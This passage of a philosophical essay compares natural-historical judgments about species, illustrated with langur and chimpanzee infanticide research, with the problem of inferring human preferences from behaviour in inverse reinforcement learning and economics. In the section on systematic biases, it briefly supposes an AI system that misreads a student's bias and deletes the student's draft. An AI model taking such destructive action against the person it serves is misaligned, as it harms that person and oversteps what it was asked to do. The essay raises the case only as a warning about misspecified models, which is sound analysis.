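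Anscombe's remark about teeth and an example that Lockhart and Lott take from cell biology both concern the gap between frequency and natural-historical judgment. The example is a study of the skeleton beneath the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. Lockhart and Lott say that if a disease deformed this structure in 99% of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract their article. This is good evidence that biologists make judgments that aren't about frequency. But it doesn't show that a record of human conduct supports one such judgment over its rivals, since the biologists had no opponent who thought the deformed cells were the sound ones.

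The theorem about preferences concerns only the gap between complete behaviour and the standard behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann obscure this slightly when they present their result as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions. In their comparison, the person's reward function takes the place of what ought to be, but knowing what a person wants doesn't settle what he ought to do. If an observer learned the woman's reward function exactly, and it ranked money above everything, we still wouldn't know whether she ought to share her fish.

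Establishing a natural norm leaves a similar question open, since a redwood's diseased roots imply nothing about what anyone ought to do. Thompson, who compares practical reason with sight, offers an answer for human beings: the reasons people have are the ones they take into account when reasoning well. If human beings who reason well take account of a neighbour's empty basket, the woman has a reason to share whether or not she feels it. Someone who rejects this account of reasons could accept everything Foot's sympathiser says about the human life form and still ask why the woman should care.

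## Deciding what a behaviour is for

To choose between "human beings share windfalls" and "human beings keep what they gain", a naturalist would probably ask what each behaviour is for. The question fits Foot's theory, since she held that a trait sets a natural norm only if it has a function in the life of the species. Biologists ask it constantly, and they have made progress even on behaviour much worse than selling fish.

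Lewens doubts that defenders of natural norms can settle their disputes this way. In *Species Natures*, he objects that they have given up both of the usual means of deciding what is true of a species. They deny that a natural-historical judgment reports either what is common or what natural selection favoured in the past. Lewens can't see what else would make one system of judgments true and a competing system false. His example is whether the human being lives to 60 or to 110, a question on which two naturalists can disagree even if they agree about the date of every death on record.

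Lockhart and Lott answer that the norm may be a range, as it is for the density of a sea otter's fur. A range can include both ages, but something has to fix its ends. Lockhart and Lott say that an otter with only 100,000 hairs per square inch would be defective, because otters, unlike most marine mammals, have no blubber and rely on fur for warmth. Someone could instead have counted that otter as sound and widened the range, so it is the function of the fur that fixes the lower end. In the village, "human beings share or keep" is a range too, and to tell whether taking from others falls outside it, an observer would need to know what human dealings over property are for.

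### Monkeys that kill infants

Hanuman langurs are Asian monkeys that often live in troops with a single adult male. When a new male drives out the old one, he sometimes bites the unweaned infants to death, and their mothers start coming back into season within days. Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied langurs in Rajasthan and proposed in 1974 that the killing was a reproductive strategy, as Sridhar (2018) recounts in *Revisiting Hrdy 1974*. Nursing keeps a female from ovulating, so a male who kills another male's infant can father one of his own sooner, which matters if he is likely to lose the troop before long.

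Richard Curtin and Phyllis Dolhinow argued in 1978 that the killing was a disorder. They thought people had altered the langurs' habitat and crowded the animals together, and that social life in the troops had broken down under the strain. In a famous 1962 study, John Calhoun had reported a similar breakdown among laboratory rats, which fought, neglected their young and killed infants when he kept them at very high densities.

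Here, too, one side treats a behaviour as part of how the animal lives and the other treats it as a failure. *Population density, social pathology, and behavioral ecology* (Moore, 1999) describes a common criticism of sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection. Critics say sociobiologists can explain anything, because they give an adaptive explanation where they can find one and dismiss the rest. A theorist who is free to do both can fit any record of behaviour, much as an observer who is free to choose the planner can fit any reward function to a policy.

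But the two sides in the langur dispute also made claims that could be tested. If crowding makes males kill, they should kill more where langurs live more densely. Sommer reports that new males killed infants after three of five changes of male in three troops at Jodhpur. Observers saw six killings and presumed five more. The results did not support explanations based on crowding or social stress, and they agreed generally, though not completely, with the reproductive one. Researchers in southern Nepal later found males killing infants where langurs lived at low density. Van Schaik and Janson write in *Infanticide by Males and its Implications* that most biologists thought the debate had been resolved by the mid-1980s in favour of the view that infanticide is a male reproductive strategy.

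Curtin and Dolhinow judged the killing to be a disorder because they thought crowding caused males to kill. Observation refuted that causal claim and so removed their reason for the verdict. Someone could still insist that a langur that kills infants is disordered, however much space it has, but they would need another reason.

### Twenty-four years at Budongo

Chimpanzees are a harder case, because a community contains many adult males. A male who kills an infant may be killing his own, and another male may father the next one. *Infanticide in chimpanzees* (Arcadi and Wrangham, 1999) describes a prolonged attack in Uganda in which a two-year-old died, and reviews the other known cases. Lockhart and Lott report that these cases varied too much to reveal a function. The killers could be male or female, alone or in company, and from the victim's community or another. They sometimes ate the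 body. Some mothers later spent more time with the killer and others less.

Lowe, Hobaiter and colleagues (2019), in *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees*, had far more data. They collected every recorded attack between 1993 and 2017 by members of one community in Uganda's Budongo Forest on the community's own infants. There were 33 attacks on 30 infants: 11 definite killings, 4 almost certain, 9 suspected, and 9 failed attempts. The 24 deaths amount to 23% of the 103 births on record. Lowe and colleagues compared four hypotheses about what the killing achieves.

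| Hypothesis | Main predictions | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual selection: a male kills so that the mother can conceive again sooner | Male attackers; very young victims of both sexes; mothers not badly hurt; killers spare their own infants and often father the next | Only males attacked in 23 cases and only females in 4; two-thirds of victims of known age were under a week old; no mother had visibly serious injuries; paternity unknown |
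| Mate competition: a male removes a future rival | Male attackers; male victims | Where only males attacked and the infant's sex was known, 10 victims were female and 5 male |
| Resource competition: the killer removes a rival for food | Female attackers; victims of both sexes | Few attackers were female |
| Meat: the killer wants food | Mostly female attackers; killers eat the whole body | In 19 cases with good evidence, observers saw chimpanzees eating the victim in 5, usually only in part |

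Sexual selection fits the evidence best. Mothers who lost an infant conceived again after 241 days on average, whereas the usual interval between births when an infant survives is 1,907 days. Lowe and colleagues think competition over resources may still explain the few attacks by females. They could not test the two most distinctive predictions, which concern paternity, because they seldom recovered a body and had no paternity results for any case with a known attacker.

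Lockhart and Lott use this research to argue, against Lewens, that more observation can help to decide between interpretations of a life form. The evidence available in 1999 left the function of infant killing open, but two decades of further observation made it much less uncertain. They add that the evidence could have supported the opposite conclusion, for instance if researchers had found a toxin wherever chimpanzees killed infants.

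They are right that the data narrowed down which of four benefits best explains the pattern of attacks. But Lewens's two naturalists disagree about whether killing newborns is characteristic of chimpanzees or a malfunction, and malfunction is not one of the four hypotheses. The study therefore compared only explanations from one side of that dispute.

### Killing the neighbours

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested the adaptive explanation against a rival. Some anthropologists had argued that chimpanzees kill one another because people disturb them by feeding them, cutting down forest or bringing disease. Wilson and colleagues pooled records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and 4 of bonobos, a closely related ape. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers had observed 58, inferred 41 and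 suspected 53, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Males made up 92% of the attackers. About two-thirds of the killings happened in attacks on another community, in which the attackers typically outnumbered the victims eight to one.

The researchers then asked which features of a community were associated with more killing. A model using only the number of adult males and the population density had 6.8 times as much support as one using three measures of human impact. The rate of killing was highest at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most. Adding suspected cases or bonobos changed the estimates for density and number of males, but no measure of human impact showed a clear effect in any analysis.

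Wilson and colleagues treat density as evidence that killing is adaptive, whereas Curtin and Dolhinow had treated it as the cause of a disorder. Their reason is that density was unrelated to disturbance and seems to reflect how much food a forest provides. Still, either side could have predicted that chimpanzees kill more where they are crowded, and how to interpret this finding depends on what researchers know about why the animals are crowded.

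*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of a benefit. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they enlarged their territory by 22%. Births rose from 15 in the three years before the expansion to 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The study compares one community before and after one expansion, but Wood and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanation, a better supply of fruit, and found no increase in fruit.

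Together these studies make it very unlikely that killing is mainly a product of human disturbance. This finding about causes does not show whether the killers are defective, and neither would the opposite finding. Foxes eat from dustbins because of people, and nobody infers that those foxes are ill. The evidence also does not support a simple statement about the species. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* points out that killings were rare in Taï, in West Africa, even when chimpanzees lived there at higher densities than they do now. The males of Taï might be failing at something that chimpanzees do, or they might be living as chimpanzees live in Taï.

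### From function to defect

At Budongo, 12 of 34 adult male chimpanzees took part in at least one attack on an infant. If the function of killing infants is to speed up a male's reproduction, are the other 22 defective?

Lockhart and Lott say that the sexual selection hypothesis is easily put as a natural-historical judgment: male chimpanzees commit infanticide in order to reproduce sooner with the mothers. If that judgment is true, then by definition a male that never commits infanticide falls short of the norm for his kind. Lockhart and Lott add that the wording is much too general, and the theory behind the hypothesis shows why. In Carel van Schaik's model, which Lowe and colleagues use, the benefit to a killer depends on how much sooner the mother will be fertile, and on the difference between the probability that he will father her next infant and the probability that he fathered this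 one. Suppose a male has risen quickly in rank, so that the first probability is 0.5 and the second is 0.05. He then has a lot to gain by killing the infant. If his rank has been steady and both probabilities are 0.3, he gains nothing and risks killing his own offspring.

A more careful judgment would therefore say that male chimpanzees kill infants when the difference is large enough. Perhaps none of the 22 was ever in that position, in which case none of them failed at anything. Lowe and colleagues had no paternity data to check this. But suppose they had complete data, and one male had repeatedly passed up chances to kill infants when doing so would have benefited him. We could infer that he probably left fewer descendants than he might have. Whether he was defective would depend on whether killing in such circumstances is part of the male chimpanzee's life or just one of several ways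 in which male chimpanzees get offspring. Showing that a behaviour benefits the males who engage in it doesn't establish that it is how males of this kind live.

Moosavi, in *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, raises the related difficulty that a standard taken from the characteristic life of the species will count unusual adjustments against individuals even when those adjustments serve them well. An example might be a male chimpanzee that gained mates by some uncommon means and had no need to kill. Moosavi would instead base the standard on how the individual organism itself would respond under various conditions. On this view, knowing what chimpanzees do is not enough to judge a particular chimpanzee.

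What a behaviour is for also depends on whose reproduction counts. Lowe and colleagues estimate that a mother whose infant dies at one week loses 473 days of her reproductive life. In three attacks, close female relatives defended the infant. Killing infants has a function for the male, and protecting them has one for the mother and her kin, so "the part it plays in the life of the species" doesn't identify a single good that both behaviours serve. A defender of natural norms can accept both as characteristic, one of males and the other of females, but then conflict is part of how chimpanzees live, a conclusion the admirer of Callicles would welcome.

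### What makes something a function

So far "function" has meant roughly what a behaviour achieves. Philosophers of biology have more exact accounts, and each adds something different to a behavioural record.

On the selection-history account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because ancestors' hearts pumped blood and those ancestors left more offspring as a result. A heart that has stopped still has this function, so the account can explain why it is malfunctioning. The account relies on facts about ancestors, which a complete record of present behaviour would not contain. These are ordinary historical facts, but using them to judge a living animal requires the further assumption that it ought to do what helped its ancestors reproduce.

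According to the causal-role account, a part's function is its present contribution to something the whole system does. Researchers can observe such contributions directly, but somebody has to choose which activity of the system matters. Moosavi shows that causes alone are not enough for natural norms. Geologists describe the life cycle of a volcano, in which each stage causes the next, yet a volcano that never erupts is not defective. She concludes that in a true natural-historical judgment, the feature and whatever it contributes to must both be good in the life of the organism. This condition excludes volcanoes, but it also means that the observers in the village would have to know what is good in human life before they could assign a function to sharing.

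A third account starts from the fact that organisms keep themselves going. The heart pumps blood, the blood feeds the organs, and the organs include the heart. A part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation that in turn maintains the part. Lockhart and Lott admit that no defender of natural norms has fully worked out an account of function, but think this one comes closest to what Foot had in mind, because she tied function to self-maintenance and reproduction. It assumes that an organism's parts are for keeping the organism going, which hardly anyone would dispute for hearts. But killing another male's infant doesn't keep the killer alive, so the account has to count reproduction as well if that behaviour is to have a function. In the village, both the sharers and the woman who sells her fish maintain themselves, so self-maintenance alone doesn't distinguish between their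 behaviours.

Lockhart and Lott insist that biologists can find functions of Foot's kind without looking at evolutionary origins. William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, could say what the heart is for without any view about how hearts came to exist. In the same way, they argue, the Budongo result describes what killing infants does within the lives of chimpanzees today. That is true of most of the measurements, but the treatment of meat is harder to fit in. A killer that eats an infant gets protein, which helps to maintain it, so both accounts that look only at the present would seem to make feeding a function of the killing. Lowe and colleagues suspect that feeding is a by-product, and they test this by looking at how it varies. If chimpanzees had evolved to kill infants partly for food, those with less meat from hunting should eat more of their victims. But the Budongo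 chimpanzees, who are poor hunters, ate few, while a community at Gombe in Tanzania, which hunts more, ate at least part of every one. The difference between a function and a beneficial by-product seems to depend here on what selection favoured.

### Hoverflies and frogs

Selection history can sometimes settle which rule applies when behaviour fits more than one. Ruth Millikan argued this in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), using the example of a male hoverfly that hovers in one place until a female passes. He would miss her if he flew straight at her, so he takes a heading that will intercept her. The angle between his heading and her direction is roughly 180 degrees minus a tenth of the speed, in degrees per second, at which her image crosses his eye. At 300 degrees per second, the angle is 150 degrees.

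Suppose that no male hoverfly has ever seen a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A second rule could match the first at every other speed but require him to stay where he is within that range. Both rules fit every flight that any hoverfly has made, just as plus and quus both fit every sum that Kripke's subject had done. Millikan replies that only the first rule explains why hoverflies with this mechanism exist today. Past males reached females because their headings varied with the speed of the image as the first rule states. The second rule's exception never helped or harmed any hoverfly, so it isn't part of the explanation. A male that stays put at 505 degrees per second therefore breaks the first rule, even if every living male has a defect that would make him do the same.

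Millikan's argument improves on counting flights by adding a history and a preference for explanations without exceptions that make no difference. Neither addition looks like an assumption about how hoverflies ought to live. The argument works because the second rule contains a clause that had no effect.

The frog's behaviour is harder to interpret. It snaps at passing flies, but also at small dark pellets. If its rule is "snap at flies", snapping at a pellet is a mistake. If the rule is "snap at small dark moving things", the frog has made no mistake but is in surroundings where the rule fails to get it food. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things flying past were edible insects, so ancestors following either rule would have eaten much the same food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that selection cannot favour one rule over the other. Millikan thinks that it favours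 the rule about food, since being small and dark never nourished a frog. Karen Neander, who also explained functions by selection history, thought that the frog's visual system had the function of detecting small dark moving things, because responding to these was how it helped frogs to feed. Each description picks out something that mattered to the frogs' success, so the reason for rejecting the hoverfly's exception doesn't apply here.

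Human sharing could easily be like the frog's snapping. If our ancestors lived in small bands where everyone saw every catch, the rules "share windfalls" and "share windfalls when others can see them" would have led to the same behaviour and the same number of surviving children. Today the woman can sell her fish in a town where no neighbour is watching, which breaks the first rule but not the second. Sharing was probably advantageous both because it fed people and because others noticed it.

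### Odenbaugh's dilemma

Even where selection history shows clearly what a behaviour is for, a moral philosopher may not want to base norms on it. Jay Odenbaugh argued in 2017 that Aristotelian naturalism faces a dilemma. He thinks the best scientific account defines function by selection history, whether genetic or cultural. If defenders of natural norms adopt this account, xenophobia and sexual violence may turn out to have functions in human life, and therefore to set natural norms. If they reject it, Odenbaugh says, their view is no longer naturalistic and may amount to vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special life force.

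Moosavi describes an earlier argument by Woodcock that gives the worry about xenophobia some theoretical support. Woodcock drew on models of how cooperation evolves. A group of altruists is vulnerable to free-riders, and some of the most effective defences in those models involve prejudice against outsiders. If that is how sharing evolved in human beings, Foot's sympathiser can't use its history to defend sharing without also defending hostility towards outsiders. Wood and colleagues found that the chimpanzees they studied had more surviving infants after killing their neighbours, but they leave open whether anything similar happened in human evolution.

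Some critics dispute the science, and claims that rape or infanticide is a human adaptation are controversial. Moosavi thinks this reply achieves little. Better research might show that neither is an adaptation, but it would be remarkable if natural selection had favoured exactly what we think is right. Most people also don't believe that a discovery about the Pleistocene could show that cruelty is a virtue.

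Lockhart and Lott reject the assumption that it is unscientific to identify functions without appealing to selection history. Biologists regularly investigate what a membrane or a kidney does without consulting its evolutionary past. This isn't vitalism, because it doesn't add a life force that moves molecules alongside the chemical causes. Biologists refer to an organism's life form to identify what the chemistry amounts to, for example that a certain series of reactions is digestion. This seems a sufficient answer to the charge of vitalism, but it doesn't help anyone choose between sharing and keeping, since neither requires a life force.

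Lott and Hacker-Wright reply that the human way of living is to act on reasons, so an account of what is sound in human life has to draw on an understanding of good reasons, which evolutionary psychology doesn't provide. On this view, xenophobia could be a defect even if it helped our ancestors. Moosavi agrees that this brings natural norms closer to ordinary moral judgment, but she points out that norms of practical reason are no more obviously natural than moral norms are. The reply also raises a problem for the observers of the village. The admirer of Callicles and Foot's sympathiser disagree about which reasons are good, and they would have to settle that before they could say what sharing is for.

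### Whether life forms are real

Lewens himself responds that life forms are indispensable to biologists but not real, which is the view behind his example of the embryologist. He calls it Kantian projectivism, since biologists project the standards onto nature. He argues that physical causes fully explain how an egg develops, so there need be no fact about which path of development is the proper one. Woodford (2016) calls the general approach methodological teleology, meaning that talk of purposes is a research tool. On this view underdetermination is not a problem, because two naturalists can use different standards, as two surveyors can measure from different benchmarks.

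Lockhart and Lott complain that the proposal leaves unclear what kind of statement "the zebra has kidneys" would be. It might be true because biologists have stipulated it, or false but useful, or an expression of a research plan that is neither true nor false. They also ask in what sense biology needs life forms. It might need them as early modern mapmakers needed ships, which satellites can now replace, or as basketball needs a ball, without which the game wouldn't be basketball. If Thompson is right, biology needs life forms in the second way. A biologist who dropped them after the early stages of research would have explained some chemistry, but would no longer have an organism for that chemistry to explain.

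Lockhart and Lott's main objection is that the embryologist has no prior world of organisms to project life forms onto. Lewens could answer that organisms are projections too, so that the difference between a plant and a rock is also our contribution. Lockhart and Lott concede that perhaps nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out, but they reply that the difference seems perfectly real and that nothing in biology gives us a reason to doubt it.

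That is persuasive about plants and rocks, but a projectivist could hold that only the disputed standards are projections, and accept that human beings really are a kind of living thing, with hearts that pump blood and children who need years of care. Thompson's argument is compatible with this position, because it leaves open whether the human life form includes a rule about windfalls. A projectivist of this limited kind would predict that naturalists will agree about kidneys, make progress on what infant killing achieves, and go on disagreeing about whether a chimpanzee that spares an infant has failed.

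## Adding assumptions that settle the answer

A disagreement like this one ends quickly if both sides accept an extra assumption. If the two observers agreed that whatever keeps a village fed through a bad winter is sound, they could compare how sharers and keepers affect the food supply and judge the woman on that basis. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have proposed more general assumptions to settle similar questions, though mostly questions about what people want. For the thesis about behavioural records, it matters how strong each assumption is and whether it is normative.

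### Three meanings of "normative"

An assumption can be normative in at least three senses:

- *Nobody can deduce it from observed behaviour.* "He picks his food by taste when he is rested and by habit when he is tired" is an example. It is an ordinary psychological claim that neither praises nor blames anyone.
- *It sets a standard of good reasoning.* "Someone who only wants money should sell where the price is highest" tells us when a person has reasoned badly, but not whether money is worth wanting.
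- *It states what is good or right.* "Human beings ought to share" is an example.

Armstrong and Mindermann need only the first sense of "normative". Since a complete policy fits every reward function, ruling some of them out requires information from elsewhere, and an ordinary fact about habit might be enough. Critics often take the word in the third sense, and object that we can tell what a man wants for dinner without holding any moral views. That is true, but it is consistent with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann invite the misunderstanding, though. They explain that they chose the word partly because these assumptions contain beliefs about what counts as approximately rational, which is the second sense, and their comparison with Hume's "is" and "ought" suggests the third.

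Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning, which give a program a few of the answers. One such assumption is that someone red-faced and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Both observers of the village could accept the assumption about anger, but the one about moral values wouldn't help them, because the admirer of Callicles thinks the villagers' moral values are what is wrong with them.

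### Nearly rational people

The most common assumption in economics and machine learning is that people's mistakes are random, so that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The formula e^(β*Q*) extends the earlier one by adding a number β for how consistently someone picks the option with the higher total value *Q*. If β is 1 and a villager sells her catch 88 times in 100 and gives it away the other 12, selling must be worth about 2 units more to her than giving it away, because 88/12 is about 7.3 and e² is about 7.4.

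With this formula, and with the right account of how people discount the future and what their actions lead to, we can infer what people want from enough data, though we still can't tell whether the man likes salad or eats it to feel rested. The method can work well. Travellers make mistakes, but nearly all of them want to reach their destinations, and Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes they prefer. The researchers then recommended routes that were 16–24% better on a global measure of quality.

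Other mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who allows only for random error has no reason to prefer this to the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. An observer who blames a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

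In the village, this assumption would partly support Foot's sympathiser. If mistakes are random, 199 people are very unlikely to keep making the same one, so they must share because they want to. But lifelong training tends to make people err in the same direction, so anyone who makes the assumption rules out the admirer's explanation without examining it. The assumption also implies that the woman wants to sell, and it leaves open whether her want or her neighbours' is the sound one.

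### Models that are slightly wrong

Nobody thinks the formula is exactly right, so it matters how far a small error in it can mislead an observer. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and their results are discouraging. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. They then ask which errors the observer's model can contain while still guaranteeing that the inferred rewards are close to the real ones.

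The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown that an error about β does no harm. If the observer of the 88 sales took β to be 2, he would put the advantage of selling at 1 unit instead of 2, but he would still conclude that selling is better.

Errors about how much people discount the future are much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the error, the observer has no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5. For example, suppose cake is worth 1 and salad 0 to the man who chooses between them, so he eats cake every evening. He values tomorrow at 89% of today, but the observer believes the figure is 90%. As before, salad would leave him rested the next day, while cake leaves him tired.

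A rival reward function adds 900 to every salad and subtracts 1,000 from every meal he eats rested. At 90% the two changes cancel, because a loss of 1,000 tomorrow counts as a loss of 900 today. Both functions then predict cake, so the observer may settle on the rival. But at the man's real rate, tomorrow's loss counts as only 890, and salad comes out ahead by 9. A helper who used the rival function with the correct rate would always serve salad to a man who wants cake. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about how actions change a person's situation.

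Small errors in the record can also mislead. Someone who very slightly prefers cake to salad might choose cake 50.1% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers salad might choose cake 49.9% of the time, so a tiny miscount would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, including the usual formula, has this weakness.

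These are worst cases. Mistaking someone's slight preference for its opposite does the person little harm, and few observers would infer a reward function in which dinner could change the reward by a thousand units. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the trouble. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use such a restriction in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the weights, and they observe an expert in whichever environments are most informative. If the expert is less rational than they assumed, the extra error is only proportional to the shortfall. This result is much more reassuring, but somebody has to choose the features, and in the village it would matter a good deal whether "a neighbour goes hungry" was one of them.

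### Learning people's mistakes

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They used simulated agents so they could check the answers. Each agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One kind of agent planned perfectly, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and six were noisy versions of these. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned, then used it to infer the agents' rewards. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards.

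| What the method took for granted | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent chooses better actions more often | 79.7% |
| The agent's goals are known in 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to perfect, and its biases can be learned from there | 86.4% |
| Only that the agent plans in the same way everywhere | 2.6% |

The score of 2.6% is roughly what the theorem would lead one to expect, because the method used neither known goals nor an assumption that the agent was nearly rational. The method was close to useless for finding out what the agents wanted, yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, and no other method predicted more than 63.6%.

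A false assumption could work nearly as badly as no assumption. Assuming perfect planning gave a score of only 8.5% when the agent was noisy but otherwise unbiased. Learning the biases also lowered scores, because the neural network planned only approximately. For perfect planners, a method with an exact model scored 98.1%, while those with learned models scored under 90%. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. They didn't test human subjects, and they admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

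Applying the method to people requires tasks in which we already know what they want, such as chess. To find a natural norm in the same way, the observers would need cases in which they already knew what was sound. They agree about breathing and digestion, but to use those cases they would have to assume that human beings go wrong about property in the same way they go wrong about breathing. The admirer of Callicles would reject that assumption, because adults scold children over property but not for breathing.

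*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning people's biases accurately requires assuming in advance some limit on the kinds of error they make. It suggests treating biases as sensible uses of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

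If an observer knows a person's bias, the bias can make that person's behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her path doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with several imperfect people at once. They don't need a model of anyone's biases, but they need a declared limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. Suppose a man eats cake nine evenings in ten and salad otherwise, each meal is worth between 0 and 1, and someone declares that he loses at most 0.09 an evening on average. If cake is better by *d*, he loses an average of 0.1*d*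 an evening by sometimes eating salad, so *d* is at most 0.9. If salad is better by *d*, he loses 0.9*d* by usually eating cake, so *d* is at most 0.1.

If a second man with the same tastes eats salad nine evenings in ten and loses at most 0.45, cake can be better than salad by no more than 0.5. Kim and colleagues prove that adding a person can narrow the range but never widen it, and that data from a sufficiently varied group can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody in the group is close to ideal.

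The limits don't come from observing how people eat. If the limit for the first man had been 0.9, his record would not have excluded anything. For the village, someone would have to declare how far the 199 sharers fall short of living well, which is what the observers disagree about.

### Choices that don't count

Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, which is difficult when those choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule under which, roughly, *x* is better for someone than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If a man chooses cake over salad when tired and salad over cake when rested, the rule doesn't rank the two, and Bernheim and Rangel accept this.

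They do allow economists to discard choices made by people who misperceived their options, such as American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They define a mistake as a choice that a person makes under suspect conditions and contradicts with choices made under better ones. Evidence that conditions were suspect can come from outside the choices, such as from a brain scan or from learning that someone read an option's description in a dark room.

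In 2008, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices alone cannot identify preferences, but that choices combined with an assumption about preferences can reveal mistakes. For example, a gambler who has just seen a fair coin land heads five times might turn down a bet that pays $11 on heads and take one that pays $10 on tails. If we assume she cares only about the money, she must wrongly think tails is now more likely, but if she simply likes tails, she has made no mistake.

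Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule gives almost the same results as ordinary economics when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that tiny errors can have enormous effects. The results probably differ because Skalse and Abate are looking for a hidden objective, which an observer can miss, whereas Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by the choices themselves. But their definition relies on a normative assumption, in the third sense, that choices are a proper guide to what is good for people simply because they are choices. Someone who thinks people can consistently choose badly will not accept that assumption.

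Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack a bolder practice, in which economists try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. In an experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear, such as people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity. But for mugs, they think economists are imagining a rational agent with settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

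*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the practice by distinguishing good reasoning from coherence. Economists can require a person's preferences to fit together without supposing that an agent inside her does the reasoning. That may well remove the need for an inner agent, but both valuations of the mug can belong to a coherent set of preferences, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

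The admirer of Callicles pictures the villagers in a similar way, but with a natural appetite inside the shell instead of a rational agent. He wants to discard every choice they have made under threat of reproach. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would allow this only if the villagers misperceived their options, for example by overestimating how angry their neighbours would be. If they know exactly what would happen to them if they kept a windfall, their choices count.

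### Charity

Some philosophers think that an interpreter must assume that people are largely reasonable. Donald Davidson wrote in *Mental Events* (1970) that we try to interpret a person as consistent, a believer of truths and "a lover of the good", all by our own standards. He thought that if we couldn't interpret someone as largely reasonable, we would have no grounds for saying that the person had beliefs and desires at all, so he did not regard the assumption as a guess that might turn out to be false.

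David Lewis took a related view in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in any circumstances, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis answers with a list of constraints on how we interpret Karl. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis calls charity, is that Karl should believe and want what he ought to, allowing for the errors someone with his upbringing and evidence would be likely to make. Lewis was confident that the right constraints would not leave us with very different interpretations to choose between. If someone proved that two such interpretations perfectly satisfied every known constraint, he said, that would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

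Charity rules out the reading on which the man with the cake wants the opposite of everything he does, because nobody could find such a man reasonable. It helps much less in choosing between "wants salad, lapses when tired" and "wants cake, is inhibited when rested", since both describe ordinary people. In the village, it may make things worse. If interpreters look for people who love what the interpreters themselves consider good, Foot's sympathiser will find 199 and the admirer of Callicles will find one. Lewis's allowance for upbringing doesn't help, because the observers disagree about which upbringing leads people into error.

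De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a more modest reason for optimism. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met this person. He infers this from other things that people value, such as their health. On his account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and she values avoiding flu at 10 units. Then the vaccination is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her, even if it brings her no other benefit.

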